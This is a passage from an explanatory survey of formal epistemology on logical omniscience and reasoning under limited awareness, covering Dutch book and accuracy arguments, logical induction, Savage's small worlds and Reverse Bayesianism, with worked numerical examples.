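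Hacking proposed considering only the worlds that are *personally possible* for the agent, meaning those she has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. An agent is irrational if her bets lose in all of these worlds. For the agent who is unsure about pi, worlds where the digit is 0 are still personally possible, and in those worlds she keeps the 0.5 she received for the bet. She has therefore not made a Dutch book against herself, and her credence of 0.5 is permissible.

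### The accuracy argument

In 1998 James Joyce argued for the laws of probability without appealing to money. His argument starts from a measure of how far a credence is from the truth, such as the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). With the squared difference, an agent whose credence is p expects a credence of x to have an inaccuracy of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is lowest when x = p. So nobody can expect to become more accurate by changing a credence without new information.

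The argument's central premise is that an agent is irrational if some other set of credences would be more accurate than hers in every possible world. The person with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain has a total inaccuracy of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each would reduce the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Predd and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of measures of inaccuracy, the credences that can be beaten in this way are exactly those that break the laws of probability.

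If the digit of pi is 1, a credence of 0.5 that it is 1 has an inaccuracy of 0.25, and a credence of 0.6 has an inaccuracy of 0.16. The higher credence is more accurate in every logically possible world, so the agent is irrational by that standard. But she cannot tell whether she should raise her credence or lower it. She has not ruled out worlds where the digit is 0, and in those worlds a credence of 0.6 has an inaccuracy of 0.36. No other credence is better than 0.5 in all the worlds that are personally possible for her. Pettigrew concludes that the accuracy argument, like the Dutch book argument, supports a weaker norm, which he calls Personal Probabilism.

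### What the weaker norm requires

Under Personal Probabilism, an agent's credences must be a weighted average of her claims' truth values in the worlds she has not ruled out. The norm becomes stricter as she works out more logic. Suppose she has credences in three claims about a raffle: A is "Ann won", B is "Bob won" and C is "It is false that neither Ann nor Bob won". C is equivalent to "Ann or Bob won", but at first she does not see this.

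| What she has worked out | Combinations of truth values left | What her credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | No restriction beyond lying between 0 and 1 |
| C amounts to "A or B" | 4 | p(C) is at least p(A) and at least p(B), and at most p(A) + p(B) |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | p(C) = p(A) + p(B) |

Before she understands C, she may even be less confident of it than of A. Once she understands it and remembers that a raffle has one winner, the ordinary laws apply to her in full.

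In 1983, Daniel Garber developed Hacking's idea to explain how a well-known fact can support a new theory. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that earlier theory could not explain. Einstein was already certain of this shift when he discovered that his new equations entailed it, so he learned a logical fact, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a credence of 0.2 that the equations were true and entailed the shift, 0.2 that they were true but did not entail it, 0.1 that they were false but entailed it, and 0.5 that they were false and did not entail it. His credence in the equations was then 0.4. On learning that they entailed the shift, he should have raised it to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67.

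The weaker norm might seem to demand nothing, because for any logical truth there could be somebody who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the norm still makes demands of people who have ruled this out. For example, he has proved many times that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p", so he is irrational if he is less than certain of it.

A more serious worry is that the norm excuses laziness. An agent who never reasons never rules anything out, so she can never break the norm. Pettigrew answers with Good's theorem on the value of information, as Hacking did. Getting logical information usually takes time and effort, and an agent should get it when the expected gain justifies them. To the person betting on pi, the digit is worth 0.2. If the bet were on the tenth binary digit, which she could look up or calculate in a minute, she would have no excuse for guessing.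 The same reasoning explains why a logic teacher and a first-year student can differ in what they ought to know. The student may reasonably be unsure of Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p", until she has filled in all four rows of its truth table.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, objects to using impossible worlds. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. He knows where every piece can go, and he would learn nothing new if someone took him through the sequence. He doubts that he gave any credence to a world where the move was safe, since it is hard to say what such a world would be like. It could hardly be one where his opponent's bishop was stuck in place. Schwarz thinks that he had all the information but failed to put it together, and that an adequate theory would have to model how agents store and retrieve what they know.

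This is a good objection to impossible worlds as an account of a player's thinking. It also casts doubt on Pettigrew's claim that nobody can rule out every world in which a sentence is false without realising it. A student who fills in the four rows of the truth table on four different days might well not notice that no case is left. But the objection does not rescue the Dutch book argument for logical omniscience. However we explain the chess player's mistake, he could not foresee the loss, and the person betting on pi is in a worse position because nobody can put the information together for her.

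### Why logic and not facts

If the bet on pi had a third option that paid 1 if the digit is 0, the sure 0.6 would be certain to be worse than one of the other two options, just as drug A was certain not to be the best drug. Someone who can't compute the digit should still take the 0.6. If ignorance doesn't make the doctor less rational, it is unclear why it should make the person betting on pi less rational. The philosopher Richard Foley objected in 1993 that people can aspire to know all the facts just as they can aspire to know all of logic. If falling short of logical omniscience were a departure from ideal rationality, falling short of factual omniscience would be one too, and nobody believes that.

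Smithies defends the difference in treatment with a thought experiment. An evil demon like the one Descartes imagined gives a person false experiences. She is wrong about nearly everything around her, but she may still be perfectly rational, since she responds sensibly to how things seem. Now suppose the demon makes logical absurdities seem true to a second victim. She believes that some contradictions are true, and that if rain always makes the road wet, a wet road proves it has rained. Smithies thinks the demon has damaged her rationality as well as deceived her. He admits that one could resist this intuition, either by following Michael Huemer and regarding the second victim as fully rational, or by following Timothy Williamson and denying that the first one is.

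Even if Smithies is right about both victims, his example concerns mistakes that any competent adult would avoid. It doesn't show that a rational person has to know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. He therefore separates ordinary standards of rationality, which take human limits into account, from ideal standards, which ignore them. The student who is halfway through her truth table meets the ordinary standards, but any ignorance of logic is a shortcoming by the ideal ones. On this view, logical omniscience is part of perfect rationality, not just a convenient falsehood like the assumption in some models of animal populations that the number of animals can be a fraction.

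David Christensen gave a reason for drawing the line between logic and fact. Recognising logical connections is part of thinking rationally, and someone who did it without limit would be logically omniscient. Even unlimited rational thinking would not reveal all the facts, because no amount of reasoning would tell the rescuers which shaft the miners are in. This seems to me a better argument than the one about the demon, but it treats computing power as part of rationality. Someone who buys a faster computer can compute more digits of pi, but few people would call her more rational for it.

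Pettigrew's account of laziness also leads to this distinction. Logical reasoning takes no effort for an agent with unlimited computing power, so by Good's theorem it should do all the reasoning there is. Gathering evidence still takes effort, since the agent has to run tests or send someone down the shaft, so it may rationally remain ignorant of many facts. If observation were also effortless, the agent would have the same reason to collect every fact. Since reasoning always takes people some effort, the argument gives them no duty to be logically omniscient.

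Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that even an ideal agent need not be logically omniscient. He adapts a case of Christensen's in which Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes down a flawless proof that a sentence L is a logical truth. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that usually ruins people's logical reasoning without their noticing. It would be dogmatic to assume the drug had not affected her, so it seems she should become less confident of L. Skipper argues that this holds even if she is in fact incapable of logical error, because whether her mind is reliable is an empirical question, and she has strong but misleading evidence that it isn't. This evidence gives her reason to doubt L, even though the laws of probability require her to be certain of it.

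Smithies replies that only a fallible logician should lose confidence. An ideal Dr. Smart remains perfectly sensitive to the truth of L, so she should conclude that her proof is probably flawed but that L is certainly true. Skipper finds this irrational, because Dr. Smart would have to regard her certainty as luck. He also objects that Smithies's view implies that the fallible logician has conclusive justification for believing L but cannot use it. Unlike the drugged logician, a baseball fan who believes out of wishful thinking that his team will win, but also has good evidence for it, could base his belief on that evidence. Christensen thinks that rational ideals can conflict, so that even a perfect reasoner in Dr. Smart's position would fall short of one of them.

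An ideal agent could avoid the conflict if it were certain that no drug could affect its reasoning. But whether a drug could do so is a fact about the world, and logical omniscience was not supposed to require knowledge of such facts.

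## Theories for agents who are unsure of mathematics

Someone betting on a remote digit of pi needs a theory that lets her give claims about that digit a credence between 0 and 1. Dropping the laws of probability would allow this, but it would also allow her to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. A good replacement has to rule out that mistake without requiring her to know the digit. It should also help her make decisions, including whether working out the digit is worth the effort.

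### Ruling out worlds by reasoning

Personal Probabilism, which Pettigrew developed from Hacking's idea of personally possible worlds, changes the least. Pettigrew adds a rule for updating credences when reasoning rules out some of those worlds. In the raffle example, suppose she has worked out that C amounts to "Ann or Bob won" but has not yet noticed that they cannot both win, and her credences are 1/4 that Ann won, 2/3 that Bob won and 3/4 in C. Only one set of weights on her four remaining worlds gives these credences.

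| World | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Both won | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only Ann won | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only Bob won | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither won | 3/12 | 3/10 |

When she remembers that a raffle has one winner, she deletes the first row and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Her credences become 1/10 for Ann, 3/5 for Bob and 7/10 for C. This is the standard rule for updating on evidence, except that she did not need a credence in "Ann and Bob did not both win" beforehand. If she plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker can offer her some bets now and others later that together lose her money in every world she considers possible.

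Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, complain that theories of this type do not explain how the agent should make decisions. Pettigrew's later version partly answers this complaint. The weights give each option an expected utility, and if several sets of weights fit her credences, she must take an option that is best on all of them. But the theory puts almost no limits on the credences she starts with. For example, if she has worked out nothing about a digit of pi, she is allowed to be 99 per cent confident that it is a 9.

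### An assistant who keeps a secret

I. J. Good suggested a way to keep the laws of probability intact. He imagined a statistician with an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who sees all the data but reports only what she has told him to report. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to a statistician who knows that pi begins 3.14159 but not that the next digit is 2.

The assistant picks random points in a circle of radius √2 and counts how many land in the square whose corners touch the circle. The circle has an area of 2π and the square an area of 4, so the share of points in the square approaches 2/π in the long run. He tells the statistician only how many points fell in "some region" of the circle. To her, the region's share is an ordinary unknown quantity. She starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates in the standard way. In the example, after 10¹⁶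 points, she is more than 99.9 per cent confident that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant knows that the share is 2/π, so he can work out from her range that pi is between 3.141592 and 3.141593 and the missing digit is a 2.

She obeys the laws of probability throughout, but only because she gives up the principle of using all the relevant information available. If she learned which region it was, she would know that its share was 2/π, and standard theory would again require her to be certain of the digit. Seidenfeld and colleagues also doubt that she could describe her own ignorance of pi precisely enough to give the assistant the right instructions. Without an assistant, she would have to keep some school geometry out of her own reasoning.

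### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. They divide the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by the amount the person has at risk. The person with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain was sure to lose 0.2 on her two bets. Each bet could cost her at most 0.6, so she has 1.2 at risk and her rate of loss is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 1/6. A small rounding error counts as only a small fault on this measure, since credences of 0.49 in each would give a rate of about 0.02.

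This version of the measure is useless for a single mathematical claim. Suppose the digit is 1 and she sells a bet on this for 0.99. She is sure to lose 0.01, which is also the most she could lose, so her rate of loss is 1. The rate would also be 1 if she sold the bet for 0.5. For such cases, Seidenfeld and colleagues divide the loss by the size of the prize instead. The degree of incoherence is then the distance between her credence and the truth, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

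An incoherent agent can still have good reason to follow Bayesian rules. Suppose an agent gives each of three horses a credence of 0.2 of winning, although one of them must win, and has to price a bet on the third horse that is called off if the second wins. A Bayesian would divide the credence in the third horse by the credence in the first or the third, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this price does not raise the agent's rate of loss, though some other prices would do equally well. They also show that the statistician does not need her assistant. Even if she knows that the region is the square, she can start by treating every share as equally likely. This is incoherent because the share is a fixed number, but if she keeps updating in the standard way, her credences will almost surely settle on 2/π and her degree of incoherence will shrink to zero.

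She can't apply the measure to herself when she needs it, because she would have to know the digit to know how far a credence of 0.6 is from the truth. The measure also gives her no way to decide whether finding out the digit is worth the effort.

### Watson and the note

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) begins with this example. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Watson then hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is clearly rationally permissible. But standard theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

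Elga and Rayo show that if Watson has a single set of credences, he cannot respect every obvious entailment and still be ignorant of difficult theorems. Weakening the laws of probability so that he must respect only obvious entailments therefore does not make room for such ignorance. To respect an entailment is to be no more confident of a claim than of what follows from it. Suppose that a proof goes from A₁ to A₁₀₀ in obvious steps. If Watson respects every step, then p(A₁) ≤ p(A₂) ≤ … ≤ p(A₁₀₀), so he also respects the entailment from A₁ to A₁₀₀, however surprising it is.

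Elga and Rayo give an agent several sets of credences, each coherent, for use in different circumstances. Suppose two people are stuck on a crossword clue whose answer ends in "MT". Both would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in those letters, but only one thinks of the word when looking at the blanks. The information a person can use thus depends on the task. Elga and Rayo represent this with an "access table", which lists the circumstances in which the agent might choose and her credences in each. She should maximise expected utility using the credences for her present circumstances. Those credences must also treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly when applied to any sentences she has in mind. She can then respect each step of a long proof when she attends to it, although she may never have all the steps available at once.

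Thinking can now be one of Watson's options. An associate of Moriarty's offers him a bet for £5 that pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence about the weather is true. The first part of the sentence amounts to "it is sunny", the middle part denies that it is both sunny and windy, and the last part amounts to "it is windy". The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this straight away and gives it a credence of, say, 0.3. If he buys the bet now, he expects to gain 0.3 × 95 − 0.7 × 5 = £25. If he works out the sentence first, he will buy the bet only if the sentence is true, so he expects to gain 0.3 × 95 = £28.50. He should therefore think first if he values avoiding the effort at less than £3.50. He examines the sentence part by part, updating on what he notices at each step, and ends up refusing the bet. The same calculation of expected utility determines whether he should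 next examine a new part, go back over an old one or think about something unrelated.

This account keeps the rule of maximising expected utility and the laws of probability within each set of credences, but drops the assumption that an agent has only one set. It is still quite demanding. In an example that Elga and Rayo report from Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player about to receive a card gives "ace" a credence of 4/52, "heart" 13/52 and "ace of hearts" 1/52. Their rule requires her to give "ace or heart" exactly 16/52 immediately, which a sensible player might not manage. Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be untidy.

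A more awkward feature is that each set of credences covers only worlds that are possible, and no contradiction is true in any of them. Watson's doubt therefore has to be about whether a *sentence* is true, which makes it partly a doubt about how words such as "or" work. This is plausible for someone confused by a formula's brackets, but less so for someone betting on pi, who knows what the question means. Elga and Rayo answer that a person's mathematical beliefs depend on her whole access table and show up mainly in what she is disposed to say and infer. Their theory also takes Watson's 0.3 as given.

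### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues try to explain what makes a credence in a mathematical claim reasonable. They want a reasoner who can't compute a remote decimal digit of pi to give each of its ten possible values a credence of about 10 per cent. They derive this result, and many others, from a single condition on a market.

In the theory of logical induction, every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for each share every day and has to buy or sell at that price. The price is its credence, so 50 cents means 50 per cent. A separate program slowly proves theorems and publishes them. The traders are also programs, and they must run in polynomial time, which means that a trader's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.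 A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

The condition is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A reasoner violates it only if a bookmaker can find winning bets by an efficient method and keep finding them. A reasoner can therefore lose to a bookmaker who happens to know one digit, or lose a thousand bets, and still satisfy the condition.

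The price of every sentence must therefore converge. Suppose the price of some conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A simple trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. Its profits would grow without limit, which the condition forbids.

The prices must also obey the laws of probability in the limit. Suppose that A entails B, but a share in A always costs 10 cents more than a share in B. Every day, a trader could sell a share in A, buy one in B and keep the 10 cents. If A is true, so is B, and the dollar the trader receives for B covers what it owes on A. If A is false, the trader owes nothing.

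The result about pi follows from a similar argument. Each day, trading opens on the claim that a new digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are so far along that no trader can compute them in time. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a share in each claim and make an average of 2 cents a share, assuming that a tenth of the digits are 7s. It could limit its risk by waiting for old claims to be settled before buying more. Another trader could profit by selling if the price stayed at 12 cents. So the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. For this to work, the digits have to get farther along very quickly, because a trader with polynomial time could compute the nth digit by day n.

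A logical inductor also learns relationships between claims before it can check the claims. If a program has a single output, "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" can't both be true. Once a logical inductor has learned this pattern from similar programs, its credences in the two claims will add up to at most about 1, even if running the program would take years. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, logical inductors also strongly trust their own reasoning, in that they expect their later credences to be better than their present ones, much as Good's theorem requires of an agent who values evidence.

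Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the condition. For any one trader, it is possible to find prices at which that trader makes no trades. The program combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can guarantee both that it will be coherent in the limit and that it will, as one might want, become certain in the limit of any general claim it sees hold for 1, 2, 3 and so on. A logical inductor may remain unsure forever of a claim that is true of every number but has no proof.

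Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it has to consider more trading programs and find prices at which their combined demand is zero. Its good properties emerge only eventually, and the proofs give poor guarantees of how soon. It also does not focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. Watson could use it to get a credence in his sentence if he had time to wait, but it would not help him decide whether to think about the sentence.

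### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues set out to describe good choices directly. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time, and never learns what rewards the other options would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues think that calculating expected utilities from a logical inductor's credences instead would fail, because the agent would need sound credences about what would happen if it took options it is not going to take. The difficulty is worst when other people can predict the agent's choice.

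In each round, the agent picks an option and states an *estimate* of the reward it will get. It also considers a large set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option in each round and predicts the reward for that option, called its *promise*. If the promise is higher than the agent's estimate, the agent counts as rejecting the hypothesis in that round. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent followed its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the total reward in those rounds minus the total it promised.

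A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. For every hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only a finite number of times, or its record keeps sinking without limit as the rejections go on.

The first condition prevents the agent from dismissing every hypothesis by making wildly optimistic estimates. The second prevents it from ignoring good advice. If the advice promises good results, the agent may go on rejecting it forever only if it also keeps testing it and the results keep falling short.

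Suppose that in each round t the agent chooses between a sure payment xₜ, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. The work needed to predict the digit seems to double every round, so the agent soon cannot work it out before choosing.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0, so the agent may reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, half of those it tests will be 1s, and the record will rise by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimate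 must be at least 0.5 in the limit.

The agent must therefore end up estimating at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These estimates average at least 0.55, so by the first condition the agent must earn at least 0.55 on average.

| Policy | Average reward when xₜ = 0.3 | Average reward when xₜ = 0.6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure payment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
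| Always take the digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the digit only when xₜ is below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Only the last policy earns enough, so the agent must learn to follow it in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each digit would do the same, although neither condition involves credences.

Suppose a hypothesis recommends the digit and overpromises, at 0.7. Its record falls by about 0.2 per test, so the agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it occasionally tests it again. Oesterheld and colleagues arrange this with an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids up to its promise but no more than its wealth. The winner pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that overpromise run out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets it bid again. In one scheme,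 the ith hypothesis gets 1/(t·i²) in round t. Over time, this adds up to an unlimited sum for each hypothesis, but all of them together receive only about 24 in the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, so over those rounds it averages less than 0.00003 per round.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount isn't enough. It learns to get at least the guaranteed payment of any option it can efficiently identify, so nobody can keep taking money from it with a Dutch book in the long run. But its estimates need not cohere as a logical inductor's credences do, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger condition could achieve both.

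### The long run and the next decision

Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality constrain behaviour only in the long run. A logical inductor could be 99 per cent confident for a million days that each new digit is a 7, then become sensible on the next day. An agent could take the worse option in its first million rounds and still meet both of Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions, because a million bad rounds do not affect an average over infinitely many.

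Neither theory requires anyone to take the sure 0.6 in the one-off bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They don't think any theory could give the right odds for a bet on an unproved conjecture, or the best way to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. They ask only that an agent who repeatedly bets on remote binary digits of pi should learn to treat them as even chances. Watson will face Moriarty's bomb only once, so this requirement doesn't guide him. Under Elga and Rayo's theory, he should read the note, but only because he already has sensible credences about what is written on it.

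## Knowing all the possibilities

Watson knows what he is unsure about, but the commuter at the ticket machine never thinks of the books of ten. A theory that allows her to be unsure of a sum does not cover the case where she overlooks a ticket. Standard decision theory avoids this problem by assuming full awareness, which means that the table includes everything relevant.

The assumption that the agent knows all the possibilities is part of the definitions. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. Specifying an act therefore requires a list of states and a list of consequences. The agent's credences in the states must also add up to 1, so the states have to cover every possibility. Finding out which state is the true one may not improve the list. For example, a test that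 shows whether a moth eats cactus will not make the conservationist think of the native plants.

Savage knew that a first list of acts and states is often too short. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer or throw it away. The cook's table has a row for each act, a column for a good egg and a column for a rotten one. But the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, so Savage splits each column in two, which gives four states. If breaking the egg into the bowl might lead to a further choice, the cook can replace that act with several, such as "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". The cook can add rows or columns for any question he thinks of, but the method doesn't deal with questions that never occur to him.

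### Look before you leap

If the table includes every later choice, a person has only one decision to make in her whole life, which is how to live. Savage compared this approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to the extreme, looking before leaping means choosing a policy now for every detail of the rest of one's life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could come close to doing it. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan this way.

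People therefore reduce their problems to what Savage called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them.

Savage could not give a general rule for selecting a small world, and he showed that a bad selection can distort an agent's credences. In his example, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on whether his family falls ill, so each outcome that looks definite in the small world is a gamble in a larger one.

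Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones gives a hot summer a credence of 0.5, and that the convertible is worth 30 to him in a hot summer and 10 in a cool one. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is hot is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is cool is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Someone who treats "the convertible" as a single outcome will infer that Jones's credence in a hot summer is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his axioms, which require consistent choices, and still give the wrong credences. The credences are right if the difference in value between the prizes is the same in every state, as it normally is when the states are numbers drawn from a drum. Savage thought that people would rarely make this mistake, but he could not find a practical test for it that did not depend on the larger world, and he called this "ground for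 caution".

Joyce avoided the distortion with a version of the theory that gives an option the same expected utility however one divides up the states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*. If Jones leaves the weather out of his table, he values the convertible at 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, the same value he gets from a table with a column for each kind of summer. But to get the single figure right, he has to average over both kinds of summer, and he can average only over possibilities he has in mind.

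### Binmore's objection

Most economists apply Savage's theory to every decision. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that it is valid only in small worlds, and compares using it everywhere to expecting Euclid's geometry to hold for triangles drawn across the whole surface of the earth. On his reading of Savage, an agent arrives at her starting credences by imagining each course of events that might follow, asking herself what she would believe after it, and adjusting her answers until they are consistent. The standard updating rule can then recover all those later beliefs from one set of starting credences, and its only use is to save her from having to remember them.

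In a large world she can't complete the process. If an event such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008 has implications she never examined, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to think again. Her new beliefs may then differ from those the updating rule gives. Greater effort beforehand would not always have helped. Nobody would fault Newton, for example, for not considering whether speeds close to that of light add up in the usual way.

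Binmore makes Savage sound more hostile to his own theory than he was. Savage found it ridiculous to plan a whole life in detail, but he still considered "Look before you leap" the right principle to study. He also found it encouraging that one can usually enlarge a small world without great difficulty until it satisfies the axioms. A defender of the theory can therefore say that a small world need only be good enough for now, since the agent can refine it when something new turns up.

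Binmore agrees that the decision maker must refine her table, but Savage's theory doesn't specify what credences she should give the new events. He proposes keeping the old credences and giving each new event a range of probabilities. Suppose that she gives "red" a probability of 1/3 and "not red" 2/3, and then realises that a ball that isn't red may be black or white. Nothing in her old table guarantees white, so its lower probability is 0. White guarantees "not red", so its upper probability is 2/3. She then values a bet on white by a weighted average of the two bounds. If the upper bound has a weight of 1/4, white and black count for 1/6 each, although together they have a probability of 2/3. Binmore admits that this is quite far from expected utility theory.

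### Unawareness is not a low credence

Being unaware of a possibility is different from having a very low credence in it. Suppose the conservationist had a credence of 0.01 that the moth would eat native plants. She would then be 99 per cent confident that it would not, and if the plants mattered to her, she would pay a little to have the moth tested on them. An unaware conservationist has no credence in either claim, so she sees nothing to test, and her credences in the possibilities she has listed add up to 1 rather than 0.99.

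A credence of 0 fits her behaviour better, since she would pay nothing for the test, but it does not fit what happens when a colleague mentions the native plants. Under the standard updating rule, a credence of 0 stays at 0, because p(H and E) is 0 whatever E is. She would therefore remain certain that the plants are safe, but she does not. No one can find out her earlier credence by asking her, because the question makes her aware of the possibility.

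Unawareness need not be anybody's fault. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the country didn't consider its contribution to climate change in choosing an energy source. Building the plant was arguably right, but the decision makers were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

### Keeping the old ratios

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed the best-known rule for revising credences when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Suppose someone is going to the cinema without knowing what is on. She considers only thrillers and comedies, and gives them credences of 0.6 and 0.4. She then remembers that the film could be a drama and gives this a credence of 0.2. The rule requires her to divide the remaining 0.8 between thrillers and comedies in the same ratio as before.

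| Film | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Drama | – | 0.20 |

In general, if A and B are incompatible possibilities in which she already had positive credences, and p₊ stands for her credences afterwards, then

p₊(A) ÷ p₊(B) = p(A) ÷ p(B).

The rule is ordinary updating in reverse. If she later learns that the film is not a drama, the standard rule takes her credences from 0.48 and 0.32 back to 0.6 and 0.4. This reverse rule applies to simple claims such as "thriller" and "comedy", but not to a claim and its denial. "Not a thriller" has risen from 0.4 to 0.52 because it now includes dramas, and if its ratio to "thriller" had to stay fixed, there would be no room for the new possibility. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

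Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences, above all that the agent still ranks her options the same way when she considers only the old states. They also distinguish new options and outcomes, which enlarge the agent's table, from new links between options and outcomes she already knew. In their account, an agent who discovers a link only assigns positive credence to something she had treated as impossible.

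### When the discovery is evidence

The rule is plausible in the cinema case because remembering dramas seems to have no bearing on whether a thriller is more likely than a comedy. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that other discoveries do bear on such comparisons. In one example, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he then sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than he did before, and this change seems rational.

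In their cinema example, the film-goer draws a new distinction within the old possibilities when she realises that the film's language may be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she had given thrillers and comedies a credence of 0.5 each. She now gives easy language 0.9, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her overall credence in a thriller is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1:1 to nearly 2:1.

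Steele and Stefánsson also cite the theory of relativity, which changed how confident physicists were that everyone would measure the same speed for light. This example is less clear, because physicists not only became aware of the theory but also came to accept it.

One could reply that the film-goer should have expected a thriller from the start, given what she thought of the owner. But she could not have drawn this conclusion without thinking of the language. Another reply is that the agent in these cases first becomes aware of something, which does not change the old ratios, and then learns something, which does. Steele and Stefánsson find the supposed learning odd, since she gets no new evidence.

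It is less odd if the agent is reconsidering *old* evidence. Suppose that before that evening, the man's credence was 0.05 in an affair and 0.95 in a warm friendship. He thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.2 if they were having an affair and only 0.001 if they were friends. When he saw the visit, he compared 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 with 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, and his credence in an affair rose to about 0.91. Then he thinks of a party, which would give friends a reason to visit secretly. If this raises the probability of a secret visit between friends to 0.02, he should compare 0.01 with 0.019, and his credence in an affair falls to about 0.34. The ratio of his credences from before the visit is still 5 to 95. But Karni and Vierø's rule applies to his credences at the time of the discovery, and their ratio does change. Applying the rule to his earlier credences would fix this, but he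 would have to remember them, which people often can't do.

Other work has modified the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states, though in the surprise party example the discovery only makes an affair less likely. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. He separates the change in the agent's awareness from the extension of her beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that a rule for extending beliefs needs a theory of how awareness changes. Steele and Stefánsson still accept the original rule where the discovery has no bearing on the comparison, but the agent has to judge for herself whether it does.

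### A column for everything else

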